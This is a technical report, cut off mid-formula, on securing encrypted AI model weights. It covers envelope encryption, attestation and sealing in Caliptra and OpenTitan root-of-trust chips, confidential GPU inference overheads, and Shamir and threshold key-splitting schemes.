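# Root-of-Trust Chips and Computing Enclaves as Holders of AI Model Key Shares

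## Encrypted weights and the devices that guard or use their key

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. To prevent copying, a developer can store the weights encrypted. The secrecy of a very large file then depends on the secrecy of one short key, the weight key. The developer can split this key into several key shares and give each to a different device, so that an attacker who breaks into one device gets nothing useful.

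Root-of-trust chips are one candidate for that job. These security processors record which firmware a machine has loaded, prove the machine's identity and guard keys, but they are far too small to run a model. Caliptra and OpenTitan are two open-source designs. The other candidates are hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them on request, and computing enclaves, which are hardware-isolated environments that can run large programs, including the model itself.

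A developer may install its model in a customer's data centre. NVIDIA, the GPU maker, names Dell Technologies and SpaceXAI as companies that use its hardware to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. The encrypted file can sit on ordinary disks there, and a thief who copies it cannot read the weights without the key. But to answer a request, the machine has to multiply the customer's input by the decrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says the technique is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of inference. So at least one machine in the customer's building must obtain the weight key. The developer can still choose which machine may obtain it and what software that machine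 must be running at the time.

### A key for the weights and a key for that key

The usual arrangement is envelope encryption. The developer encrypts the weights W under the weight key K, then encrypts ("wraps") K under an outer key M, which stays inside a guarded device or service. Storage holds Enc(K, W), which is huge, and Enc(M, K), which is tiny. Neither is of use to someone without M. To replace the outer key, the developer re-encrypts a few dozen bytes and leaves the large file unchanged. To admit another site, the developer wraps K again under that site's outer key.

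In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a key management service outside the enclave holds the outer key. The enclave that will run the model opens an encrypted channel to the service and sends it the wrapped weight key and a signed report of the software the enclave has loaded. The report includes a public key that the enclave has just generated. The service checks the report, unwraps the weight key with the outer key, encrypts the weight key to the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so the customer's host computer, which relays the messages, cannot read the reply.

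The weak point is the service's access policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the access policy on the outer key and has the service decrypt them, all without breaking any cryptography. Splitting the weight key guards against this attack, because a bad policy edit at one holder would release only one share. The benefit depends on the holders having different administrators. If the same account controlled three devices, an attacker who took it over could get the shares from all three.

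### Measurement, attestation and sealing

Before a device releases a key, it needs evidence of what is running at the other end. That evidence starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the firmware, software or configuration that a device has loaded. In a typical boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and updates a register by the rule r′ = H(r ‖ h), where r is the old value, h the new hash and H the hash function. If someone alters one byte of the operating system, the final value changes, and nobody knows a practical way to choose components that would restore the original value.

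The measurement should also cover configuration. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* chip specification includes debug settings in the measurement because an open debug port can expose a tenant's unencrypted registers to the operator even when all the code is genuine. A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is free of bugs. It is also useful only to those who know which source code produces which hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend, among other methods, fully reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results.

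In attestation, the device signs a statement containing the measurements and sends it to a remote party. The device that proves its state is usually called the attester, the party that checks the statement against known good values is the verifier, and the party that acts on the result is the relying party. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an example in which a GPU signs a report with a private key that NVIDIA fused into it at manufacture, and the virtual machine using the GPU adds measurements from the CPU. NVIDIA's attestation service, as verifier, compares both with reference values. The model owner, as relying party, can then send the decryption key into the virtual machine.

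In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, by contrast, the key management service does its own checking, so it is both verifier and relying party. This takes more work to build, and the paper warns about mistakes in checking attestation documents. Delegating the check instead requires the relying party to trust the verifier, which in NVIDIA's example is the company that made the GPU. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, says the field has long needed attestation infrastructure that works across vendors and that customers can verify.

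Sealing means encrypting a secret so that only the same device, in an approved state, can decrypt it, without involving a remote party. A simple way to do this is to derive the encryption key from a secret unique to the chip and the measurement of its current firmware. Suppose a chip seals a key share this way and writes it to ordinary flash memory. If a thief moves the flash to another board, the derived key will be wrong because the chip there has a different secret. It will also be wrong if an attacker installs modified firmware, because the measurement changes. The share stays unreadable in both cases. A legitimate firmware update changes the measurement too, so the designer has to provide a way to re-seal the share for the new version, and attackers will look closely at that process.

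### What each device stores, computes and runs

A root-of-trust chip stores a secret unique to it, keys derived from that secret, and measurements that the rest of the machine sends it during boot. It hashes, signs and encrypts small pieces of data. Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip, such as a CPU, a GPU or a drive controller, whereas OpenTitan is also available as a standalone chip. Caliptra keeps its most valuable secrets in a hardware vault that software cannot read; firmware can only direct the hardware to use them.

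Both the vendor and the owner sign Caliptra's firmware. If the surrounding chip has a hash of the owner's public key in its fuses and provides it to Caliptra, Caliptra refuses any firmware not signed with the matching key. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image itself and includes that key in its attestation. A remote party can then detect a wrong owner, but the chip will still boot.

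An HSM does a similar job for a whole organisation. It may store thousands of keys, and it signs, decrypts or unwraps with them on request without handing them out. It also enforces rules on their use, such as requiring two administrators to approve an operation. The manufacturer signs its firmware, and the organisation's administrators decide when to install an update and who may use which key. Some models also run small programs that the customer writes. CHIPS Alliance already has vendors use an HSM on the production line to sign the identity certificates of new Caliptra root-of-trust chips.

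Unlike a root-of-trust chip, a computing enclave can run almost any program that an ordinary server can. It keeps its data in memory that the processor shields from the host's operating system, and loses that data at shutdown. Some current enclaves have no persistent storage of their own, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention as an obstacle to running a key service inside one. Anyone who builds the enclave's software image can change its code at any time, but this changes the image's measurement, so a key holder that checks attestation will refuse it. The image runs on firmware that only the CPU and GPU makers can sign. An enclave's flexibility also makes it more exposed, because when the enclave is an entire virtual machine, an attacker might get in through its operating system or background services.

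### Thirty-two bytes and a terabyte

Guarding a key takes far less memory than running a model. A 256-bit weight key takes up 32 bytes, while a model with one trillion parameters at eight bits each takes up 10¹² bytes, about a terabyte, or some 31 billion times as much. One trillion is within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic give for the largest models of mid-2025, which is hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 183 GB of usable memory on an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre GPU. The weights of the trillion-parameter model alone would therefore fill five such GPUs and about half of a sixth.

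A conventional (dense) language model uses all its weights for every token, the word fragment it reads or writes at each step. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network and so uses far fewer weights. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models in the benchmark, has 228.7 billion parameters, of which 6 billion (2.6%) are active for a given token. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model that occupies a terabyte would still read about 26 GB per token. The next token may need a different 26 GB, so the whole terabyte has to stay readily accessible. A root-of-trust chip can't do this, though it can easily handle a 32-byte secret.

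### Running inference on protected weights

The machine that runs the model combines a confidential virtual machine on the CPU with a confidential GPU, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the two connect. A CPU feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, isolates the virtual machine from the host. The GPU starts with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware then agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties establish a shared secret over a line that others can read. Attestation comes next, and the GPU accepts programs only after it succeeds.

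The virtual machine then obtains the weight key, decrypts the weights in its own protected memory and encrypts them again under the session key. It places the result in a "bounce buffer", shared memory that the host can read but that contains only ciphertext. The GPU fetches the data from there, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts the weights into its own protected memory. The weight key never has to leave the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also sketch a variant in which only the GPU can obtain the key and the CPU passes along ciphertext that it cannot decrypt.

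Sources differ on what protects the weights once they reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted even in GPU memory, while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU decrypts data on arrival and processes it inside a protected region. The second account, from the manufacturer, seems safer to plan on. According to it, the hardware does not defend against sophisticated physical attacks. For a model that needs six or more GPUs, protection also depends on the GPU generation. In the older Hopper generation's eight-GPU mode, traffic between GPUs is unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA says its newer Rubin generation extends the protected domain to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

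The June 2026 benchmark by Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, gives the most detailed account of how much this protection slows models down. They used one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each workload from the same disks with protection on and off. With well-tuned software, protection reduced MiniMax-M2.7's throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, with 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 tokens out and 32 requests in progress. Shortening the output to 256 tokens raised the loss on eight GPUs to about 14%. On a single GPU with the serving software as shipped, an eight-billion-parameter model lost roughly 35 to 39%, because protected mode made the program wait for each result to come back before it could prepare the next step. A patch removed nearly all of that loss in tests with another model.

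Other measurements are less flattering:

| Source | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200 GPUs, tuned | about 1.5% or 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 GPUs | 1.0–7.5% |

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, report throughput losses of 13 to 27% on Blackwell hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one Hopper GPU and found gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to protected throughput. Measured against ordinary throughput, as in the Blackwell benchmark, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Software and workload probably explain much of the spread. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on the GPU ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, and they attribute the slowdown to the link between the virtual machine and the GPU. An operator with untuned software should expect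 to lose 15% or more, but losses in the low single digits look attainable.

Asad and Grunseid did not time start-up or attestation, which is when the machine receives its key. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. If so, a slow chip holding a key share would delay the start of the service but would not slow its answers.

A small chip could therefore take part without delaying inference, but the machine with the GPUs still ends up with the whole weight key and the unencrypted weights in its memory. The remaining questions are what a chip that cannot run the model can do to protect it, and where that protection ends.

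## What Caliptra and OpenTitan can do with a secret

A share holder has to receive its share without exposing it, keep it through a power cut, and later compute with it or re-encrypt it for the machine that runs the model. Caliptra and OpenTitan both contain the cryptography for this. On OpenTitan, the code that handles the share can run inside the chip, as part of the owner's firmware. With Caliptra, that code has to run in a neighbouring controller, which calls Caliptra for the cryptography and holds the share unencrypted between calls.

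### From a fused secret to identity keys

Every Caliptra block starts from a 512-bit seed in fuses, which are bits that a manufacturer can burn but never restore. The seed differs from chip to chip and is stored in scrambled form. When the chip powers on, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the seed with a key built into the circuit, producing the unique device secret (UDS). The hardware derives a first identity from the UDS and then clears the UDS, so firmware can never read it.

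The later identities follow DICE, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. DICE derives the secret for each boot stage from the previous stage's secret and a measurement of the code about to run:

CDIₙ₊₁ = HMAC(CDIₙ, mₙ₊₁)

HMAC is a keyed hash, mₙ₊₁ is the measurement, and CDI stands for "compound device identifier", which is a secret despite its name. Each CDI serves as the seed for a key pair. The same chip with the same firmware therefore arrives at the same keys on every boot without storing them. Each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's public key, so a remote party can follow the chain from the vendor's signature down to the firmware now running. CHIPS Alliance specifies four identities:

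| Identity | New input to the derivation | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | the UDS | the chip vendor |
| LDevID | random bits that the buyer may burn into fuses | the IDevID key |
| First-stage alias | hash of the first firmware stage, debug state, owner's key | the LDevID key |
| Runtime alias | hash of the runtime firmware | the first-stage alias key |

The buyer's random bits protect against someone who copied the UDS at the factory or in transit. That person could compute the IDevID key but not the LDevID key, if the buyer burned the bits in after delivery and recorded the new identity. The buyer can do this only twice, because Caliptra has two 16-byte slots for the bits.

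The two aliases tie the identity to software. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in the runtime firmware and gains full use of the runtime alias. The first stage has withheld its own secret from the runtime firmware, so the attacker cannot work back to earlier secrets in the chain. When the owner installs a fixed version and restarts the chip, the measurement changes and Caliptra derives a new secret, which the attacker cannot compute from anything learned about the old one.

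### The Key Vault

The Key Vault, the hardware that holds these secrets, consists of numbered slots. Firmware names a slot and an operation, and gets back only the result. For example, when a remote party asks for signed measurements, the firmware passes the measurements to the signing engine and points it to slot 8, which contains the seed of a post-quantum signing key. The engine rebuilds the private key from the seed, signs the measurements, and returns the signature.

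For the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's firmware. The Key Vault should stop this attacker from copying a key. The attacker can still use the key while in control of the chip, because the hardware cannot distinguish a malicious request from an honest one, but the misuse ends when the owner regains control. The hardware also clears the vault after a fatal error or when someone opens the chip for debugging.

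A key share that arrives from outside does not get this treatment. Caliptra's general-purpose commands put imported keys under a weaker form of protection.

### The cryptographic mailbox

Those commands arrived in version 2.0, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* defines them. Other parts of the chip send requests through a mailbox, a 128 KiB buffer that only one caller can lock at a time. To import a key, the caller writes the key and its intended use into the mailbox. Caliptra's firmware adds a header, encrypts everything with AES-GCM (a cipher mode that also detects tampering) and returns a 128-byte package. The firmware keeps no copy, so the caller sends the package back with the data each time it uses the key.

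Caliptra generates a new random key for encrypting these packages at every reset, so packages from before the reset become unusable. The caller must then re-import its keys or have Caliptra derive them again. CHIPS Alliance's main specification instead describes the keys as staying in an encrypted part of Caliptra's internal memory, with the caller receiving a handle. The runtime specification is more detailed and defines the message formats, so it is probably the one to follow.

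The mailbox offers the following operations:

- hashing, and HMAC for authenticating messages
- deriving new keys from existing ones
- AES-256 encryption and decryption
- random number generation
- signing and verifying with ECDSA or with ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme
- agreeing on a shared key by elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman and, since version 2.1, by the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM

Signing keys that come in through the mailbox have no connection to the DICE chain, so a signature made with one shows that the signer had the key but doesn't show anything about the firmware that was running.

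AES-GCM becomes unsafe if one key encrypts too many messages, so each package includes a usage counter. Caliptra stores the latest count in a small internal table. If a caller submits an old copy of the package to get a lower count, the counts won't match and Caliptra can reject it. Caliptra has an error code for when the table is full.

Caliptra's callers are other hardware blocks on the same chip. Each request on the internal bus carries a hardwired number that identifies the block it came from, and Caliptra uses this number to let only the block that locked the mailbox read the reply. Which blocks can call depends on how the chip maker integrates Caliptra. In passive mode, Caliptra serves a security controller that the chip maker designed. In subsystem mode, it comes with a companion processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the firmware specific to that chip.

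Other blocks then send their requests to the MCU, whose firmware passes them on. CHIPS Alliance's *External Mailbox (MCI Mailbox) Commands Spec* lists the requests these blocks can make. They include key import, AES, Diffie-Hellman and signing, but not HMAC or key derivation, so only the MCU can use those two unless its firmware adds commands for them.

### The path of a share through a Caliptra chip

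To see how well this protects a key share, suppose a developer wants to send one to the MCU's firmware, which will hold it.

The MCU requests an ML-KEM public key from Caliptra and sends it to the developer along with an attestation. The developer uses the public key to establish a shared secret and encrypts the share with that secret. Caliptra recovers the secret and returns it to the MCU only in encrypted form, so the MCU never has the secret in plaintext. But when the MCU then has Caliptra decrypt the share, the AES command returns the plaintext to the caller, which leaves the share in the MCU's memory.

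The MCU then has to store the share. One command derives a key from the secret behind either IDevID or LDevID and a 32-byte label chosen by the caller. This key is the same after every reset. The MCU can turn it into an AES key, encrypt the share and write the ciphertext to ordinary flash. After a power cut, it repeats the derivation and decrypts the share. As with sealing, the ciphertext cannot be decrypted on another board.

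This still falls short of sealing, which also requires an approved state. Caliptra computes the IDevID and LDevID secrets before it measures any firmware, so the derived key depends only on the device. Any MCU firmware that Caliptra authorizes can derive the key, including an old version with a known bug if it passes the rollback checks. In version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance added a third source, a root key for the chip's owner, but chips that have enabled OCP L.O.C.K., a key protocol for storage drives, cannot use it.

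CHIPS Alliance says that Caliptra does not seal secrets directly. It suggests using an external device, such as a TPM (a separate security chip found in many servers), that releases a secret only if Caliptra can sign with a particular key. Caliptra derives that key from the measurements it has collected, including the history of updates since power-on. If a chip starts with firmware A and then updates to B and C without a restart, its history is A→B→C. After the next power cycle it starts directly with C, so the key differs and the secret stays locked. To avoid this, the chip can query Caliptra before the restart for the public key it would have with the history C, and re-seal the secret to that key. The prediction does not work across a change in Caliptra's own firmware, so the operator has to install the new Caliptra firmware on the running chip first.

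To release the share, the MCU decrypts it, which leaves it unencrypted in the MCU's memory again, and has Caliptra re-encrypt it for the recipient. In practice, the MCU's firmware holds the share, and Caliptra supplies the keys that protect it in storage and in transit. An attacker who takes over that firmware gets the share, even though Caliptra's own secrets remain safe. A key that Caliptra derives itself is better protected because it can pass from one command to the next as an encrypted package, without being exposed to any other firmware.

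### New behaviour has to live around Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance discourages designers from closing this gap by adding a command that decrypts a share straight into a package, or one that checks the recipient before releasing anything. It intends chip makers to adopt Caliptra's hardware and firmware code unmodified, and a company that wants to use the Caliptra trademark for the full subsystem must also take the MCU hardware and several other blocks unchanged. This policy helps attestation because, if everyone runs the same code, experts can review it once and verifiers need to know only a few hashes. However, logic for holding shares then has to go into the MCU's firmware or, in passive mode, into the chip maker's own controller.

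In subsystem mode, Caliptra checks the MCU's firmware before it can run. It copies the image into memory that the MCU cannot yet access, hashes it, and lets the MCU run it only if the hash matches a signed list, which can cover up to 127 images. The owner must always sign the list, while the vendor decides whether its own signature is also required. If the vendor does not require its signature, a data-centre operator could install share-holding firmware by itself. Otherwise, the operator has to persuade the vendor to sign a list that includes it.

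### OpenTitan's key manager and sealing

OpenTitan's first production design, Earl Grey, is a complete small computer with its own processor, 128 KiB of working memory and 1 MiB of flash on the chip. The owner's firmware runs on that processor, so it can receive, store and send a share in encrypted form without exposing the share to any other device.

OpenTitan has a hardware key manager that works similarly to Caliptra's use of DICE. It holds an internal secret that firmware cannot read. During boot, the secret advances through three stages, one belonging to the company that made the chip and two to the owner. At each stage, the hardware uses KMAC, a keyed hash, to compute a new secret from the old one and additional inputs. The inputs to the first stage include a root secret in fuses, a seed in protected flash, the chip's identifier and the state of its debug controls. A later stage adds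 a second seed that belongs to the current owner.

Firmware cannot ask for the internal secret, but it can ask for keys derived from it:

key = KMAC(internal secret, salt ‖ version ‖ destination)

The salt lets the firmware create as many independent keys as it needs. The firmware also chooses the destination, which is either a register it can read or one of three hardware engines, for AES, KMAC and public-key arithmetic. A key sent to an engine travels over dedicated wires and never appears in memory.

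Each boot stage sets a maximum version number, and the hardware will not derive a key with a higher one. New firmware can therefore derive old keys to read old data, but old firmware cannot derive new keys. Suppose version 3 of a share-holding program has a flaw that version 4 fixes. The owner raises the maximum to 4 in the new firmware, which re-encrypts the share under a version-4 key. An attacker who restores the old firmware cannot use it to decrypt the share, unless a copy encrypted under the old key has survived.

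OpenTitan also has a way to avoid re-sealing data after routine updates. Its key manager maintains two chains of secrets. The attestation chain includes the firmware's hash, so it changes with every update. The sealing chain uses a value that the firmware's signer writes into the image's signed header, so sealed data survives an update as long as the signer keeps that value the same. However, a sealed share is then only as safe as the signing key, because anyone who can sign firmware can copy the value into a malicious image and unseal the share.

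The project supplies a cryptographic library for the owner's firmware. It covers AES, hashing, message authentication, key derivation, random numbers, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures and key agreement. The library stores each key in memory as two random-looking parts that must be combined to recover it, which makes the key harder to infer from power consumption. For keys from the key manager, the library's key structure contains only the salt and version, and the hardware delivers the key itself to the cryptographic engine.

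A share-holding program on OpenTitan could thus keep its share in on-chip flash, encrypted under a sealing key. When a valid request arrives, it would decrypt the share in the chip's own memory, encrypt it for the recipient and erase the plaintext. As on the MCU, the firmware handling the share can briefly read it. But the OpenTitan chip does little else, whereas the MCU also has to start and manage a large processor. The OpenTitan firmware should therefore be smaller and have fewer bugs, though how much smaller depends on the owner.

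### Who owns the chip

OpenTitan's read-only boot code starts a first stage signed by the company that made the chip, and that stage starts firmware signed by the chip's owner. To transfer ownership, the current owner signs an unlock command. The next owner then loads a configuration containing its own public keys and signs an activation command, after which the chip accepts the new owner's firmware. The transfer also replaces the owner's seed, so the new owner cannot derive the keys that sealed the previous owner's data.

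Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents this as a move away from co-signing by vendor and owner, which Caliptra requires. A model developer could therefore buy OpenTitan chips to hold key shares, take ownership of them and put them in a customer's building, where the customer could neither change the release rules nor approve new firmware. If the developer finds a flaw in its own code, it can ship a fix the same day. With Caliptra, the customer or cloud provider that bought the server normally owns the chip and the keys that sign its firmware, and that may be the party the developer wants to guard against. The developer can check from the attestation whose key approved the firmware, but it cannot make the owner install anything.

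### Compared with an HSM

An HSM arrives with its management functions built in. The two chips supply mainly the cryptography and leave most of the management to firmware:

| Function | Typical HSM | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent key storage | yes | only for its own identity; surrounding firmware could add it | yes, in on-chip flash that firmware manages |
| Rollback-proof counters | yes | only for firmware versions; surrounding firmware could add short ones | for firmware versions; firmware could add others |
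| Authentication of callers | people and programs | hardware blocks only; surrounding firmware could add the rest | firmware could add it |
| Rules per key | detailed | type of use only; surrounding firmware could add more | type of use, export and version; firmware could add more |
| Audit log | yes | missing; surrounding firmware could add it | firmware could add it |
| Backup | encrypted copies | missing; surrounding firmware could add it for shares | firmware could add it for shares |
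| Certification | common | missing for the block alone; possible for the product around it | firmware cannot add it; depends on the product |
| High speed | yes | missing | missing |

The holder needs a counter that can only go up, so that it can detect when an attacker has restored old data. Suppose the MCU keeps a list of revoked recipients in external flash, encrypted and authenticated. An attacker could copy the flash, wait until the developer revokes a compromised machine, and then write the old copy back. The old list would decrypt correctly, and the holder would accept the revoked machine again. The MCU has a command for burning fuses, and since a burned fuse never returns to zero, a row of spare fuses can serve as the counter. The firmware could put the counter's value into the label from which Caliptra derives the storage key, and files from before the last increment would no longer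 open. A row of 64 fuses allows only 64 increments, which is enough for revocations but not for counting every release. OpenTitan's flash is inside the chip, where an outsider cannot easily swap it, so its firmware can keep much longer counters.

An HSM typically identifies its callers by password, smart card or client certificate. Caliptra identifies only the hardware block that sent a request and cannot distinguish between programs running on that block. A key package does not identify its caller either. The format reserves 160 bits for a "domain" and its metadata but does not yet use them, so any block that obtains a package and has access to the mailbox could presumably use the key. The only restriction attached to the key is its type of use, such as AES or HMAC. The MCU's firmware would have to enforce conditions like "two administrators must agree" or "only for a machine with this measurement".

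The Caliptra subsystem keeps two logs, one for debugging and one listing measurements, but neither is required to record the use of keys, and a single command clears them. The surrounding firmware could build a better log using one of the 27 measurement registers that Caliptra leaves free for it. If the MCU logged every release and extended the register with a hash of each entry, an auditor could replay the log and compare the result with a signed copy of the register to detect deleted or altered entries. The registers lose their contents at power-off, so the auditor would have to collect a signed copy before each shutdown. A compromised MCU could also leave a release out.

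The lack of a backup function matters less here than it would in an HSM that holds the only copy of a company's signing key. A chip that holds one share in a 2-of-3 splitting needs no backup, because the other two shares are enough to rebuild the key and a replacement chip can then get a fresh share. Exporting a share for backup would only give attackers another copy to look for.

Firmware cannot add certification, and many organisations may only use cryptographic modules that have passed FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. CHIPS Alliance leaves certification outside Caliptra's scope and expects the maker of the surrounding product to seek it if customers want it. It sets conditions for chip makers that plan to do so, such as dedicated hardware for moving the secret fuses into Caliptra and a way to destroy those secrets by burning every bit. In subsystem mode, Caliptra 2.0 marked keys derived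 for storage as not meeting the standard because it could not fully erase the fused secrets behind them. The specification for version 2.1 no longer has this warning. For OpenTitan, Google reports test coverage above 90% and more than 40,000 tests a night, which is good evidence of care but not certification.

An HSM is the better finished product. But outsiders can inspect the designs of the two chips, the chips cost little, and Caliptra may already be in the server. Each feature marked "firmware could add it" in the table would need security-critical code that somebody has to write, review and maintain, and a buyer should include the cost of that work in the price.

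### Why neither chip can handle the weights themselves

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example occupies about a terabyte. Caliptra's mailbox buffer holds 128 KiB, so the weights would fill it 7.6 million times. Earl Grey's working memory is the same size, and its flash would hold only about a millionth of the model.

Decrypting the weights piece by piece and passing them on would be slow on either chip. Caliptra's ordinary hashing and AES commands take at most 4,096 bytes of data each, so a terabyte would need about 244 million commands. If each took one millisecond, the job would take almost three days. OpenTitan is limited by its connection to the host. A four-wire serial link at 50 MHz, a generous assumption for a chip of this kind, carries 25 MB per second, so reading in a terabyte of encrypted weights would take 11 hours, and sending the decrypted weights back out would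 take another 11.

Inference is even less feasible. Even with a mixture-of-experts design, that model must read about 26 GB of weights per token. OpenTitan would need over 17 minutes to receive those weights over the same link, before doing any arithmetic.

Version 2.1 of Caliptra has one command that avoids the 4,096-byte limit. It decrypts data in place, in memory elsewhere on the chip. Its 32-bit length field allows up to 4 GiB per command, so a terabyte would take 233 commands. CHIPS Alliance designed the command for the MCU's encrypted firmware, and the specification contradicts itself on whether it works for anything else. One passage allows other images in any boot mode, but the command's own entry restricts it to the encrypted-firmware boot. CHIPS Alliance gives no speed for the command and says that Caliptra does not have to support high-speed data encryption. The command would also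 leave the weights unencrypted in the surrounding chip's memory, which would need its own protection.

### What is available now

OpenTitan is further along as a product. Google announced on 4 March 2026 that the chip, made by Nuvoton, was shipping in Chromebooks on general sale. Google was also working to deploy it in its own data centres and expected to finish later that year. Neither use involves key shares for AI models. To hold key shares on OpenTitan, a developer could buy the chip or have its own made, but would have to write the firmware and find a way to connect the chip to the customer's servers.

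The first generation is also only partly protected against quantum computers. It can check its boot firmware with a post-quantum signature scheme, SLH-DSA, but Google lists ML-KEM and ML-DSA only for a second-generation part in development. Caliptra 2.1 already has ML-KEM. Someone who records an encrypted share on its way to a first-generation chip today might be able to decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Whether this matters depends on how long the weights will be worth stealing, which may be only a few years for many models.

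Caliptra has no launch date of its own because it ships inside other companies' processors and drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA backed the project when it began in 2022, which makes wide adoption plausible, but a buyer can't tell from this which products contain it. For version 2.1, the runtime specification is numbered 1.0, while the main specification is numbered 0.1 and still contains editors' notes about parts to fix, including the list of fuses. A chip with a Caliptra 1.x block can attest to its firmware but lacks the cryptographic mailbox. Anyone planning to use Caliptra for key shares should therefore ask the chip vendor which version the product contains, whether it includes the MCU, and who must sign the MCU's firmware.

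Google says that engineers are adapting hardware blocks from OpenTitan for Caliptra. This reuses well-tested designs, but one flaw could affect both chips. A developer who gives one key share to each, hoping they won't fail together, would need to check which blocks they have in common.

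## Ways to split a key and which of them the chips can compute

How much a chip has to compute depends on how the developer splits the key. With Shamir's scheme, the chip only stores and releases its share. With partial decryption, the chip has to do elliptic-curve arithmetic with the share, which OpenTitan allows and Caliptra's commands do not. Either way, the recipient enclave ends up with the whole weight key.

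### Shamir sharing and reconstruction

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard way of splitting a secret. It works because two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through any single point. To let any two of three holders recover the secret, the developer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder a different point on the line.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime. Take the prime 17, the secret 11 and the random slope 5. The line is f(x) = 11 + 5x, and the three holders receive:

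f(1) = 16, f(2) = 21 = 4, f(3) = 26 = 9 (mod 17)

Suppose holders 1 and 3 release their shares. The recipient multiplies each share by a Lagrange coefficient, a number that depends only on which holders took part:

λ₁ = 3/(3 − 1) = 10, λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3) = 8 (mod 17)

Dividing by 2 here means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The recipient then adds the results to get 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17.

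A thief who has only the first share, 16, learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 16, a secret of 1 with a slope of 15, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Because the developer chose the slope at random, each secret is as likely as it was before the theft. More computing power does not help the thief, even if it comes from a quantum computer.

For a t-of-n splitting, the developer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1:

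f(x) = K + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

K = Σ λᵢ f(i), where λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participating holders j

For a 256-bit weight key, p must be slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶, and each share is about as long as the key. The whole key K exists on the developer's machine before the split and in the recipient enclave after reconstruction. Each holder only ever has its own share and does no arithmetic with it.

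Plain Shamir sharing doesn't detect a wrong share. If holder 3 sends 10 instead of 9, the recipient computes 240, which is 2 modulo 17, and gets a wrong key. Authenticated encryption of the weights reveals that something is wrong but not which holder caused it. The developer can fix this by signing each share when splitting the key. Each holder stores the signature and sends it with the share, and the recipient rejects any share whose signature doesn't match.

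### All-of-n combination

In an all-of-n combination, the key depends on a secret from every party, and a single missing secret makes it unrecoverable. There are two common ways to build one:

K = s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ … ⊕ sₙ

M = KDF(s₁ ‖ s₂ ‖ … ‖ sₙ)

The first formula combines the secrets bit by bit with exclusive-or. A developer who already has a weight key K can draw all but one of the secrets at random and calculate the last so that the result is K. The second formula feeds the secrets into a key derivation function. Each party can choose its own secret, but nobody can choose the result M, so M normally serves as an outer key that wraps K. If a party changes its secret, M changes and somebody has to wrap K again.

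*Establishing a Secure Sharing Environment Using Partial Cryptographic Keys* (Rashid, 2025) describes a version for computing enclaves. Each participant checks the attestation of every enclave in a group and sends each enclave a partial key. Each enclave combines the partial keys into the complete key, which the enclaves then use to communicate with each other. Every enclave therefore holds the complete key, so an attacker needs to break into only one of them. The storage-drive protocol OCP L.O.C.K. is also an all-of-n system.

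Requiring all n shares makes a key harder to steal than requiring fewer, but also makes it less available. Suppose each of three holders is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others. A 3-of-3 key is then unavailable about 3% of the time, and a 2-of-3 key about 0.03% of the time. If an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each holder, again independently, the chance of getting the key is one in a million for 3-of-3 and about 300 in a million for 2-of-3. A model developer can usually wrap the weight key again after a failure, so losing the secret causes downtime but not the loss of the weights.

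### Partial decryption with threshold ElGamal

Partial decryption splits a private key and never reassembles it. The usual scheme is a threshold version of ElGamal encryption that uses points on an elliptic curve, where xG means the point G added to itself x times. Computing xG from x is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover x from xG.

The developer chooses a private key x, publishes the public key Y = xG, and splits x into Shamir shares x₁, …, xₙ. The prime modulus is now the number of points in the group that G generates. To wrap a weight key K, the developer draws a random number r and computes:

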